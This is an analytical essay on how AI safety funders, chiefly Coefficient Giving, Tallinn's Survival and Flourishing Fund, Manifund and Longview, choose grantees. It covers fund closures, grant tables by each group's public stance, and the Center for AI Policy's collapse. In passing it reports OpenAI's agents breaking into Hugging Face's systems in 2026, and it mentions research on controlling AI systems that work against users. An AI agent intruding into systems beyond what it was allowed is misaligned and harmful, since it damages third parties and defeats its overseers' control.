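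The separation was meant partly to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. To ease the separation, Open Philanthropy promised $2 for every $1 that others gave the LTFF over six months, up to $3.5 million. It supplied two-thirds of the combined money, a larger share than before, but how much it paid depended on what other donors gave. The offer excluded anyone who seemed to give over $20 million a year to the field, which presumably ruled out Tallinn. Donors eventually gave enough to claim the full match.

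The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) became more independent of its largest donor, but EA Funds later merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. The merger announcement, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, acknowledged that the merger was in some tension with the aim of diversifying funding. Early in 2026, EA Funds was still planning to hire full-time leaders for the LTFF, but a few months later the managers decided to close it.

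Caleb Parikh, the last leader of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave several reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other grantmakers had entered the field, and he and his colleagues had found work that seemed more useful. He also wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complicated for CEA or put its reputation at risk, including grants to individuals, grants to companies, and grants for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Over time, he began adjusting what he would consider funding to suit CEA. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

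This is similar to what happened at Open Philanthropy after 2024, when staff raised their standard for grants that might trouble Good Ventures. At the LTFF, the pressure came from the charity that handled the paperwork and would have been responsible for a bad grant. Advocacy could lose funding this way even if every donor to the fund supported it. But Parikh did not name any grant he had dropped, and some of the obstacles would have applied equally to a researcher who did no advocacy and wanted to be paid as an individual.

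The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applications and similar projects, partly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million, approximately, went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds started as a replacement. The fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation. Most of the fund's grants will be below $150,000, and it will still consider the kinds of grants that caused friction at CEA.

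Lundin works full time, whereas LTFF managers usually had other jobs in the field. Parikh thought the change was a loss, since full-time grantmakers rarely know any area well enough to back an overlooked or "low status" idea with confidence. The former manager who commented on Bergal's post took nearly the opposite view, that busy part-timers had relied on their personal networks, which made it much easier for people already known to effective altruists and rationalists to get money than for promising strangers. Both could be right. The old LTFF was probably good at funding the strange ideas of people its managers knew, and the new fund may be fairer to outsiders with more ordinary plans.

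### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund's regrantors can make a grant without persuading a colleague, which avoids the averaging problem. The average grant on the platform was roughly $26,000 in 2025.

Regrantors also choose what to work on differently from LTFF managers. Bergal explained that the LTFF asked managers to spend at least five hours a week on whatever applications arrived, although many did less, while regrantors spend their time on the grants that excite them most. Bergal considered reorganising the LTFF this way, but guessed that it would then miss a number of good applications. An LTFF applicant could expect someone to read the application and reply, even if slowly, whereas a Manifund applicant who interests no regrantor may get no money and no explanation.

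This arrangement should suit people with extreme views who have at least one friend among the regrantors, but it doesn't help those who have none. It also removes a safeguard, because some grants that seem merely unexciting to one person seem harmful to another, and a regrantor doesn't have to consult the other person. In the discussion of Bergal's post, Parikh said experienced LTFF managers were particularly likely to see such harms.

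Manifund relies on publicity to make up for some of this. Regrantors post their reasons, so critics can object and donors can stop trusting someone whose explanations are poor. But publicity can also deter grantees and regrantors. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the LTFF's money went to grants it did not report publicly. Some of those grantees might have refused a Manifund grant, and a regrantor worried about their reputation may avoid a campaign group they would have supported in private.

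### The Emerging Challenges Fund and its small donors

Longview designed its Emerging Challenges Fund for people who wanted to give to AI safety and related causes without choosing a project. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 (Longview Philanthropy, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, 2025), an average of about $690. Longview asked the usual question of whether a project would reduce catastrophic risk, and also whether a wide range of donors could understand and appreciate the case for it.

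Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, noted that the fund might not consider projects that were valuable but hard to explain. He recommended the fund after reviewing it for Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give more. He disclosed that Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, because it had helped to create the fund and had written its public reports.

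Work can be easy to understand without being widely appealing, and the difference matters a lot for MIRI. Its older mathematical research was hard to explain to anyone outside a small circle. It now demands that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence, which takes a sentence to explain but which many donors would reject. Donors who chose work that was easy to understand would therefore have favoured MIRI's campaign over its research, while donors who chose work with broad appeal could have excluded both.

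The published grants suggest that broad appeal played some part in the choice of grantees. In 2024, Longview Philanthropy gave $733,000 to six European civil society groups working on the EU's AI Act, and smaller sums to the Horizon Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a nuclear policy group and a forum for unofficial talks between the United States and China. The 2025 grants also went to policy and research. An official could support all of this work without much embarrassment. But this is weak evidence of a bias against groups with more alarming messages, because the fund made only a handful of grants a year and never published a list of the groups it turned down.

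Longview Philanthropy supports riskier projects through private funds, including one for AI, that are open to donors who give more than $100,000. It sends the funds' reports only to those donors, which it says lets it support more ambitious, uncertain or confidential work. A group with unusual views might therefore still get money through Longview, but from a few rich people whose names and reasons stay private. Small donors got the safer list, even though they would have no reputation to lose by backing such a group.

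The small donors' money may also have made less difference than it seemed to. Townsend thought the fund was more likely than the LTFF to support projects that Open Philanthropy or Longview's rich clients would otherwise have paid for. If so, a gift to the fund partly freed up those larger donors' money for their own priorities.

Longview is now closing the fund, having granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. It says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund takes a lot of attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The LTFF closed at about the same time, which left Giving What We Can without either of the funds it had relied on. It approached eight possible replacements, but its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that only one was ready for evaluation in 2026, and that one works on nuclear weapons. Someone with $1,000 for AI safety can still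 give to the Transformative AI Fund without an outside evaluation to rely on, or choose a group themselves.

### Individuals who choose for themselves

Private donors don't have to convince a committee, and a few have supported groups that most institutions avoid. Michael Dickens, who favoured advocacy in *Where I am donating in 2024*, publicly compared many organisations before choosing the American branch of Pause AI.

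MIRI has received far larger gifts from individuals. In May 2021 it announced about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, its largest donation ever, and about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin. The anonymous gift was about twice the $7.7 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended a year earlier. MIRI still did mainly research then, so neither donor was necessarily funding a campaign to stop AI, but the gifts could have helped keep MIRI running while it changed its strategy.

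Buterin gave Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency that other people had sent him unasked, to the Future of Life Institute in the same year. The institute valued the donation at about $665 million, nineteen times the total that the LTFF granted in its nine years. The institute may have received considerably less, since selling so many coins would have pushed down the price.

One person's windfall thus gave the institute enough money to campaign and make grants for years. Although it is openly alarmed about AI and campaigns for a pause, it has also funded quieter work, including research fellowships named after Buterin.

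Buterin, who would try legal liability first, seems more cautious about a halt than the institute he funded. This difference has less effect than a similar one would have at Coefficient Giving, because Good Ventures can decline next year's grants if it dislikes a strategy, whereas Buterin had already given the coins away. If Buterin had instead promised $50 million a year, the institute's leaders would have had good reason to ask how he felt about a pause before they called for one.

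Buterin was worried enough about AI to choose the institute, but the size of his gift depended on the price of a coin he had never asked for, and the institute chose its later campaigns itself. The gift therefore fits poorly with the idea that donors and grantees end up together because they agree.

### Donors from the AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If the company's pledge means 5% of all its shares, it would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. One percent of that would be $750 million, more than all the donors in the first section's table combined gave to AI safety in 2025.

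None of that sum is reserved for AI safety. Pledges also take time to become grants, and the shares could fall sharply before anyone sells them. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. She expects much of the early spending to go to making the transition to advanced AI go well, which could cover retraining programmes as easily as a campaign to halt AI development.

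Many of these donors will probably rely on advisers such as Coefficient Giving, and Longview's private funds are an obvious choice for an employee who suddenly has a few million dollars to give. The Long-Term Future Fund said its managers were also advising new funds, and reported a lot of interest in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. The choice of adviser could matter as much as the donors' own opinions. An engineer who asks Coefficient Giving for a list of good charities will probably see fewer campaigners recommended than one who follows Soares's rankings on Lightcone Commons.

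Some Anthropic staff have been close to the AI safety field for years. Zhang and his co-authors believed that the company had hired several independent researchers whom the LTFF once paid to study the inner workings of language models. Anthropic's leaders also talk about giving in terms familiar to effective altruists. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalled a car journey he took with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, when both were doctoral students with almost nothing to give. They discussed how to investigate which charities do the most good.

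These donors may also be worried about the danger. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI would go really badly at 25%, the same as the median answer in the survey of field leaders described earlier. But people who still work at Anthropic presumably think it is better to build advanced AI carefully than to leave it to others, and people who campaign for a halt reject that judgment.

Groups that want the companies stopped should therefore expect little from most current employees. These employees also have a financial reason not to give, since a successful halt would reduce the value of any shares they had not yet sold. There will be exceptions. Employees who resign because they are frightened keep the shares they have earned, and might be unusually generous to campaigners. Others may want an enforced slowdown if it binds every company, because Anthropic would not fall behind its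 competitors. Tallinn, himself an Anthropic investor, already gives to groups that want a halt.

Whether the campaigners would accept is harder to predict. A group that attacks Anthropic while taking its founders' money would look compromised, and might soften its criticism without noticing. Refusing a willing donor has a precedent, since Paul Christiano's research organisation mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. But MIRI takes grants from Tallinn, some of whose wealth comes from Anthropic. A campaigner who accepts those grants but refuses an engineer's would need to explain the difference, perhaps by noting that Tallinn has publicly called for a pause and the engineer still works at Anthropic.

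Pooled money makes it harder for a grantee to refuse donations from AI companies' staff. Some donors to Lightcone Commons are anonymous, and a grantee paid from such a pool may not know whether some of the money came from those staff. To be sure, the grantee would have to ask the platform to exclude those donors from its grant, or turn the grant down.

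## Which grantees each donor funds

Coefficient Giving and SFF have each explained how they choose grantees. Their grant records for 2023 to 2026 show that they fund most of the same research groups, and in 2026 Moskovitz helped to pay for a campaign to pause AI. The donors therefore don't sort grantees by alarm, which would mean SFF mostly funding groups that predict catastrophe and Coefficient mostly funding groups that don't.

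### Fourteen groups by public stance

Three of the groups compared here make a halt their main demand. MIRI wants an international treaty against superintelligence, PauseAI organises protests and lobbying through national branches, and ControlAI asks legislators to support a ban on superintelligence.

Another three groups warn of catastrophe but don't campaign mainly for a halt. The AI Futures Project wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Palisade Research seems to fit here because it chooses experiments that show officials and the public how AI systems could escape control, though it could reasonably go with the research groups.

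The other eight do research, training or policy work and have no official estimate of the risk, although some of their staff publish alarming estimates of their own. METR tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research looks for ways to control AI systems that may be working against their users. FAR.AI does technical research, MATS trains new researchers, Epoch AI measures AI progress, and Timaeus studies how neural networks change during training. GovAI and the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank, work on policy.

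The table's totals are in millions of dollars. The columns for Tallinn and Moskovitz come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, plus money Tallinn gave through Lightspeed Grants in 2023. They include matching pledges, which some groups may never have collected in full. The Coefficient figures are minimums. A dash means the total includes no published grant, which is not evidence that the donor turned the group down.

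| Public stance | Group | Coefficient Giving | Tallinn, through SFF | Moskovitz, through SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | MIRI | – | 1.7 | – |
| Halt | PauseAI | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Halt | ControlAI | – | – | – |
| Warning | AI Futures Project | – | 3.8 | – |
| Warning | Palisade Research | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Warning | Center for AI Safety | 7.3 | 8.0 | – |
| Research or policy | METR | – | 6.2 | – |
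| Research or policy | Redwood Research | 41.9 | 1.1 | – |
| Research or policy | FAR.AI | part of over 30 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Research or policy | MATS | 28.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Research or policy | Epoch AI | 72.2, including a 68.0 renewal | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Research or policy | Timaeus | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Research or policy | GovAI | 3.4 | 1.7 | – |
| Research or policy | RAND | funded, no total | 1.0 | – |

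METR's figure includes $3.2 million for the team at the Alignment Research Center that became METR. The Center for AI Safety's figure includes money for its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The LTFF has no column because it mainly funded individuals and new projects, and its usual limit of $200,000 per grant was too low to change most of these totals much.

The Coefficient figures vary in reliability. About $23.6 million of the MATS total comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, an online database entry labelled "failed source check". Without that grant, MATS's total is $4.8 million, which includes $660,000 from a list of Open Philanthropy grants and $732,631 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the programme's winter 2023–24 session. Redwood's total is more reliable because TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m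 grant* gives the exact amount of the main grant, $36,566,000 in November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) records the other $5.3 million. Epoch's total consists of Coefficient's three-year, $68 million renewal and two earlier grants worth $4.2 million from the Open Philanthropy list.

Coefficient has published grants to two of the three warning groups and seven of the eight research and policy groups, but to none of the halt groups. SFF has funded every group in these three categories except ControlAI. No large donor gives only to the halt groups. The closest are individuals such as Michael Dickens, who chose PauseAI's American branch.

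### How little of Tallinn's SFF money goes to halt campaigns

Tallinn has called for a pause in AI development, but the groups that campaign for one get little of his Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) money. In 2023, PauseAI received $20,000 through Lightspeed Grants, according to SFF. Lightspeed also recommended $88,900 for an "AI Moratorium Movement" project and $30,000 for an "AGI Moratorium" project. The three amounts made up about 1.4% of Lightspeed's $9.6 million.

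MIRI got $54,000 in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and thirty times as much in 2025. MIRI was openly pessimistic in both years. Nearly all the money came from the Freedom Track, and Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on it both times. The track directed over four times as much money in 2025, which explains part of the increase. MIRI may also have needed the money more by then, since it had been living partly on large cryptocurrency gifts from 2021. In 2026, it received nothing for its own general support.

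In 2026, Tallinn's share of PauseAI's funding was $1,017,000 for the global organisation and $38,000 for the German branch. SFF's list has no grants to either in the previous two rounds. PauseAI's American branch, which appealed for money on Manifund under the title "SFF main round did us dirty!", does not appear on the list at all.

MIRI and PauseAI together received no more than 5% of Tallinn's money in any SFF round from 2024 to 2026. Over the whole period, halt groups received an average of $0.9 million each, warning groups $4.9 million, and research or policy groups $2.4 million. These averages are crude, because a think tank can use more money than a protest movement and a single 2023 grant accounts for half of METR's total. Still, Tallinn doesn't seem to give more to groups that are more alarmed. He, or the recommenders he trusts, seem to want a variety of approaches, including halt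 campaigns.

ControlAI is not on SFF's list for these years. It evidently raises money elsewhere, perhaps from private donors or from the half of Tallinn's giving that the list omits. A halt campaign can therefore operate without SFF's published support, but ControlAI's absence from the list does not show whether Tallinn approves of it.

### Moskovitz's money by another route

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 call for applications named Tallinn as the funder, but when the grants appeared, 70 of the 115 entries named both Tallinn and Moskovitz. The entries add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, $9 million of it in matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. PauseAI's global organisation was to receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz.

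SFF lists the two amounts without saying which man gave which. In an earlier round with two donors, it listed the amounts in the same order as the names, so Moskovitz presumably gave the $480,000. If the order were reversed, he would have given PauseAI over $1 million.

In October 2025, Moskovitz distanced himself from effective altruists who want a pause. He may have later changed his mind, but SFF's donors back recommenders, so he could also have supported PauseAI because he trusted a recommender who wanted to fund it. If SFF let him adjust the final amounts, as it does Tallinn, he also chose not to remove the grant.

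Nearly half a million dollars of Moskovitz's money went to PauseAI through SFF's procedure, while Coefficient's staff have published no grant to it. His wealth and opinions are the same whether he gives through SFF or Coefficient, so the procedure seems to matter at least as much as his view of a pause. The comparison is imperfect because he funds Coefficient's grantees jointly with Tuna, through Good Ventures, while SFF's list names him alone.

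PauseAI received 1.7% of Moskovitz's money in the round and 3.1% of Tallinn's. The difference fits their views, but it is small for two men who disagree publicly about pausing AI. Moskovitz paid 32% of PauseAI's grant, compared with 60% of the money for all the projects that he and Tallinn both supported. That could be a mild sign of reluctance, but he paid even smaller shares for two projects that don't campaign for a halt, with 8% of the nearly $3 million for Oath Technologies and 26% of the grant to Atlas Computing.

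Most of the grants that Tallinn made alone went to groups that are not usually considered extreme. In this round, he was the only donor to METR, GovAI, the Center for AI Safety, the AI Futures Project and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Moskovitz, the more cautious donor, joined him in funding Palisade and PauseAI, which are among the more alarmed groups. Moskovitz may have skipped the GovAI grant because he already funds the group through Coefficient.

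Moskovitz's largest contribution, $3,011,000, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, two years after the two men argued over whether Good Ventures was blacklisting the rationalist community. He also gave $25,000 towards a history of Leverage Research, a controversial group with ties to the same community, and $435,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program through the charity MIRI. He seems much less worried about such associations than he was in 2024, at least when other people recommend the projects.

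The round also settles part of the earlier dispute about conservatives, since it shows that right-of-centre groups can get Moskovitz's money. He gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn — Independent AI Alignment Research* lists a separate grant of $423,500 to the same think tank for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. The Institute for Family Studies, a more socially conservative group, got $295,000, all of it from Tallinn.

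### Palisade and the Center for AI Safety

Palisade is the clearest case of a group alarmed about AI risk that both large donors support. Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research — General Support* records a grant of $1,680,000, and Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records another $1,843,463. Both describe Palisade as studying how AI's skill at hacking, deception and persuasion could affect the risk of catastrophe. In 2025, Good Ventures gave Palisade more than SFF recommended, even if SFF's matching pledge is counted in full.

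Timaeus is a useful comparison because it does technical research and doesn't campaign. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,557,000, slightly less than it gave Palisade at around the same time. In 2025 Tallinn's recommenders at SFF favoured Palisade, the more alarmed group, by about four to one, recommending $1,133,000 for it and $276,000 for Timaeus. But in 2026 Tallinn contributed $685,000 to Timaeus, including a pledge, and $482,000 to Palisade. Because the preference reversed within a year, it is more likely to reflect the groups' budgets and a new set of recommenders than Tallinn's view of the risk.

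The Center for AI Safety is the best evidence that donors with different views of the risk fund different grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) recorded a grant of $5,160,000 and described the group's work as technical research and field-building. Two more grants followed in early 2023. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) recorded one of $1,433,000. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) recorded the other, of $4,025,729, and added the word "advocacy" to the description of the group's work.

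The centre published its extinction statement the next month. Five months later, Open Philanthropy gave it $1,866,559 as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations (*Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, 2023). Tallinn then became a much more important funder. Through SFF's main round and a smaller committee, he gave the centre and its lobbying arm about $5.1 million in 2024, up from $1.4 million in 2023.

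This is roughly what one would expect if the group lost a cautious donor and gained a worried one because it had become more alarmed in public. But Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving. It could have disliked the group's advocacy, doubted its management, or expected other donors to support a newly famous organisation. It had funded an organisation whose stated purpose was to reduce existential risk, so it cannot have objected to the subject. Tallinn's support later fell too, to about $1.1 million in 2025 and $0.5 million in 2026.

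The AI Futures Project has received $3.8 million from Tallinn, and Coefficient has published no grants to it. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, was on Habryka's 2024 list of people Open Philanthropy had shut out. Habryka was less sure that Redwood belonged on the list, and a year later Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million. His list has held up well for MIRI and Kokotajlo but poorly for Redwood and, since Moskovitz's SFF grant, for Lightcone.

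### FAR.AI and its five donors

Both large donors fund FAR.AI, though the smaller of the two may contribute little. In January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the principal supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

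FAR.AI planned to use the money to increase its research staff from 15 to more than 30 and start a technical governance team. It also planned to train at least 20 fellows a year and hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two. In the announcement, FAR.AI said that AI was developing rapidly and that safety was becoming harder, but it did not give a probability or date for a catastrophe or ask anyone to stop building anything. Donors with quite different views of the risk could therefore support this programme without settling their disagreements.

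FAR.AI did not publish how much each donor gave. SFF's recommendation for 2025 was $919,000, or about 3% of the total, and most of that was a matching pledge. Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants that year from an AI safety budget of about $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. The AI Safety Fund had just over $10 million for all its grantees. Even if Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and CSET had each given FAR.AI $2 million, Coefficient would still have supplied around $23 million, unless some large donor was missing from the list.

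The five donors also overlap somewhat. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both helped fund the AI Safety Fund, and Open Philanthropy provided the money to found CSET. FAR.AI described its funding as diverse and said this would help it withstand changes in donors' priorities. It would probably cope well if SFF stopped funding it, but it would have to abandon most of the expansion if Coefficient did.

The same imbalance exists among the research and policy groups. Besides FAR.AI and RAND, the five other groups that both donors fund received at least $147 million from Coefficient, including Epoch's $68 million renewal, and about $7 million from Tallinn. Even without that renewal and the doubtful MATS grant, Coefficient gave them about eight times as much as Tallinn did, so their budgets depend mainly on Coefficient.

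A larger sample suggests that the overlap is not just a result of choosing well-known names. Open Philanthropy's list includes 25 consecutive AI grants from around early 2025, made to 19 named organisations and people. Ten of the 19, including SecureBio, Global Shield and the Oxford AI governance programme, also received SFF money between 2023 and 2026. The ten exclude two universities where SFF funded different research groups from Open Philanthropy.

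### Grantees that turn a donor down

METR is the only one of the eight research and policy groups without a published Coefficient grant in the table. Coefficient is unlikely to be penalizing it for alarmism, since its public manner is calm. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, according to Habryka. METR may have continued to avoid that money after it became independent. Moskovitz's name is also missing from METR's 2026 SFF grant, which is equally consistent with METR avoiding his money and with him not being interested in funding it.

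METR has a strong reason to be careful about whose money it takes, because it tests models from companies in which its potential donors have a stake. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, yet METR accepts Tallinn's money, including a $1,426,000 matching pledge, the largest in SFF's 2026 round. If conflicts of interest explain why METR has no Coefficient grant, METR must be applying a narrower rule than refusing anyone with money in an AI company.

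Redwood does similar outside scrutiny with funding from Coefficient. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist investigated alongside two METR researchers. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, TNW reported. Redwood is funded largely by Moskovitz and Tuna, while METR has no published grant from Coefficient. OpenAI accepted both groups as outside investigators, and their different donors evidently did not keep them from doing the same work.

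A table of grants doesn't show whether a missing grant was refused by the donor or by the grantee. This matters most for groups that campaign against AI companies, since they have the most to lose from appearing to depend on investors in those companies. PauseAI and MIRI have both accepted Tallinn's money, so neither objects to all funding from AI investors. ControlAI might, in which case its empty row would reflect its own policy more than either donor's decisions.

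### What explains the pattern

Not all large donors favour the more alarmed groups. Coefficient has published no grants in this period to groups calling for a halt, and its largest grants went to groups with no official estimate of the risk. Tallinn's funding doesn't rise steadily with a group's level of alarm either, since he gives less to groups that demand the most drastic action than to groups that only warn.

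The idea that donors penalize any group that raises alarm also fits the grants poorly, since Coefficient supported Palisade twice and the AI Futures Project received SFF's largest recommendation in 2025. Any such penalty would have to fall almost entirely on groups that demand a halt, and even they received $1.5 million from SFF's two donors in 2026.

At the extremes, there is some evidence that donors divide grantees by how alarmed they are about AI. MIRI, PauseAI and the AI Futures Project all have money from Tallinn and no published grant from Coefficient, and the Center for AI Safety came to depend on Tallinn as it grew more outspoken. But if this were the general pattern, Moskovitz would avoid PauseAI, and calm groups would rely on Coefficient and get little attention from SFF. Tallinn has funded all eight of the calm groups here. At most, Coefficient declines to fund the most alarmed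 groups, while Tallinn funds groups across the whole range.

The type of work a grantee does explains more of Coefficient's choices. Its biggest grantees do research or train researchers, as Resolution does, and Palisade's experiments are close enough to research to qualify. But Coefficient has also funded some advocacy. Open Philanthropy's early 2025 list includes $2,320,000 for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, both explicitly for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. Both groups ask governments to prepare for disasters in general, which AI companies have little reason to oppose.

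Coefficient has funded alarmed researchers and mild advocates, but has no published grant to advocates of a halt. Neither alarm nor advocacy alone seems to rule out a group. The obstacle is more likely the demand for a halt, or the public campaigning that usually goes with it. It is unclear which, because none of the fourteen groups argues for a halt only in private meetings with officials, or holds street protests for something modest, such as safety testing.

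The size of a grant is harder to explain than the chance of getting one. Coefficient's published totals range from $1.6 million for Timaeus to $72.2 million for Epoch, though neither group is especially alarmed about AI risk. Most of Epoch's total comes from its three-year renewal. Palisade's total of $3.5 million is almost the same as GovAI's $3.4 million. Once Coefficient decides to fund a group, the amount probably depends on how much the group can use, which is a lot for laboratories that need computing power and dozens of researchers.

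### What the records leave out

The *AI safety funder bulletin* could not estimate the total of Coefficient's unpublished grants. If these include the most politically delicate grants, some groups with a dash in the table may have received money that outsiders cannot see. A single unpublished grant to MIRI would disprove the claim that Coefficient never funds halt groups, but bringing MIRI close to Redwood would take tens of millions of dollars. The claim that Coefficient gives Redwood far more than MIRI is therefore safer than the claim that it gives halt groups nothing.

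Tallinn's giving outside SFF, about half of his total, creates a similar problem. If a tenth of it went to halt campaigns, they would receive about 6.5% of his total giving in 2026, compared with 3.1% of his SFF grants. If most of it did, halt campaigns would be a major part of his giving. Even then, he would be a poor example of a donor who funds only those who share his views, because his 2026 SFF grants include METR, GovAI and many other groups that do not campaign for a halt.

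The table omits political donations because they are not grants. Leading the Future, a political action committee opposed to AI regulation, started with over $100 million, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that committees supporting AI safety had become a major funding force in the midterm elections by October 2026. American law bars foreign nationals from contributing to elections, so Moskovitz could donate to these committees but Tallinn, an Estonian, presumably could not. A donor who avoids giving grants to campaigns to halt AI might still back candidates who want strict limits on it, and the table would make that donor look less interested in restrictions than they are.

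The hardest gap to correct for is that some groups never applied. PauseAI may have read the public remarks by Moskovitz and Habryka and decided not to ask Coefficient for money. If so, the dash in PauseAI's row is accurate, but Coefficient didn't reject it.

Unpublished grants, political gifts and missing applications could change the finding that Coefficient does not appear to fund halt groups. They would not change the finding that Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded the same organisations, and undisclosed grants would, if anything, increase the overlap. The finding that Moskovitz supports PauseAI also holds unless SFF's list is wrong or the payment falls through, since SFF warns that it may not complete every recommendation. The Center for AI Safety's move from one donor to the other is less certain, because a single unpublished Coefficient grant after 2023 would mean that Coefficient had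 not fully stopped funding it.

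## Applicants who find no matching donor

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strict rules on advanced AI and was open about its fear of catastrophe, but it did not ask for a halt. In 2025 it asked both cautious and worried donors for money. Eight of them turned it down, and it shut most of its operations that June. If donors mainly look for grantees who share their level of alarm, CAIP should have appealed to the more worried ones.

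### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had never worked in politics. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. By January 2025 it had a staff of ten. It wanted a law requiring private audits of the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe, the executive director, thought a worldwide ban on superintelligence research would probably protect people better if governments could enforce it. But when CAIP mentioned a ban or a pause, congressional staff gave blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

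In May 2025, Green-Lowe published an appeal for about $1.6 million a year. CAIP had $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. In 2024, several donors had each given at least $100,000 after a half-hour call, and he had hired people expecting this to continue. CAIP's funding then fell by more than half.

The eight that refused were Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF, Manifund, MIRI, the writer Scott Alexander and the grantmaker JueYan Zhang. Green-Lowe said none of them had offered specific criticism. Some had better options, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP was not a good use of money.

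Open Philanthropy's rejection email, which he later published, was a little more specific than this suggests. In it, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It said CAIP's lobbying record was better than staff had first thought, but still short of an "especially high bar" for groups of CAIP's legal type. These groups, known as 501(c)(4)s, can lobby far more freely than ordinary charities under American law, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax.

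One LTFF manager thought CAIP blurred the danger of AI killing everyone with lesser problems such as unreliable software, and feared it would give up frankness for influence. This was nearly the opposite of the worry that Coefficient Giving's critics would expect. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP openly discussed the risk of extinction, but the manager did not respond to them directly. Another LTFF manager, who had worked at CAIP, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. MIRI's reasons are not public, but it is very unlikely to have thought CAIP was too alarmed about AI.

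CAIP's record was mixed. It held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. A commenter who worked in government relations called the team strong and experienced. A former employee wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked a clear direction. The employee added that two founding members had left early. Several people who knew the donors told this employee that such problems explained the refusals better than a general opposition to advocacy did. None of them thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

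Other commenters suspected that donors feared press coverage linking AI lobbyists to their rich backers, or wanted to protect their investments in AI companies. Neither theory had direct evidence, and the second fits poorly with the fact that money from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, had supported CAIP.

Lobbying did not disqualify a group either. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation for both its charitable and its lobbying work. That group focused on more moderate bills, so CAIP's stronger demands may have hurt its chances. But doubts about CAIP's management and political skill are enough to explain most of the refusals, and Green-Lowe, the main source for the rest of this account, had a strong motive to look for other causes.

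The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in 2024, which would have covered about two months of CAIP's 2025 budget. Green-Lowe hoped for more in 2025 but expected no payment before September, and SFF had announced that it would limit grants to 501(c)(4)s. CAIP is not among SFF's 2025 grantees, perhaps because it had already closed. CAIP says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

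### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in teams on safety projects, has come close to ending several times. Its organisers ran the ninth edition without funding. When they appealed for money for the next one, five donors offered $7,000 on Manifund, which would return the money unless the camp raised another $21,000. By January 2025, one of the organisers was appealing again in *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025).

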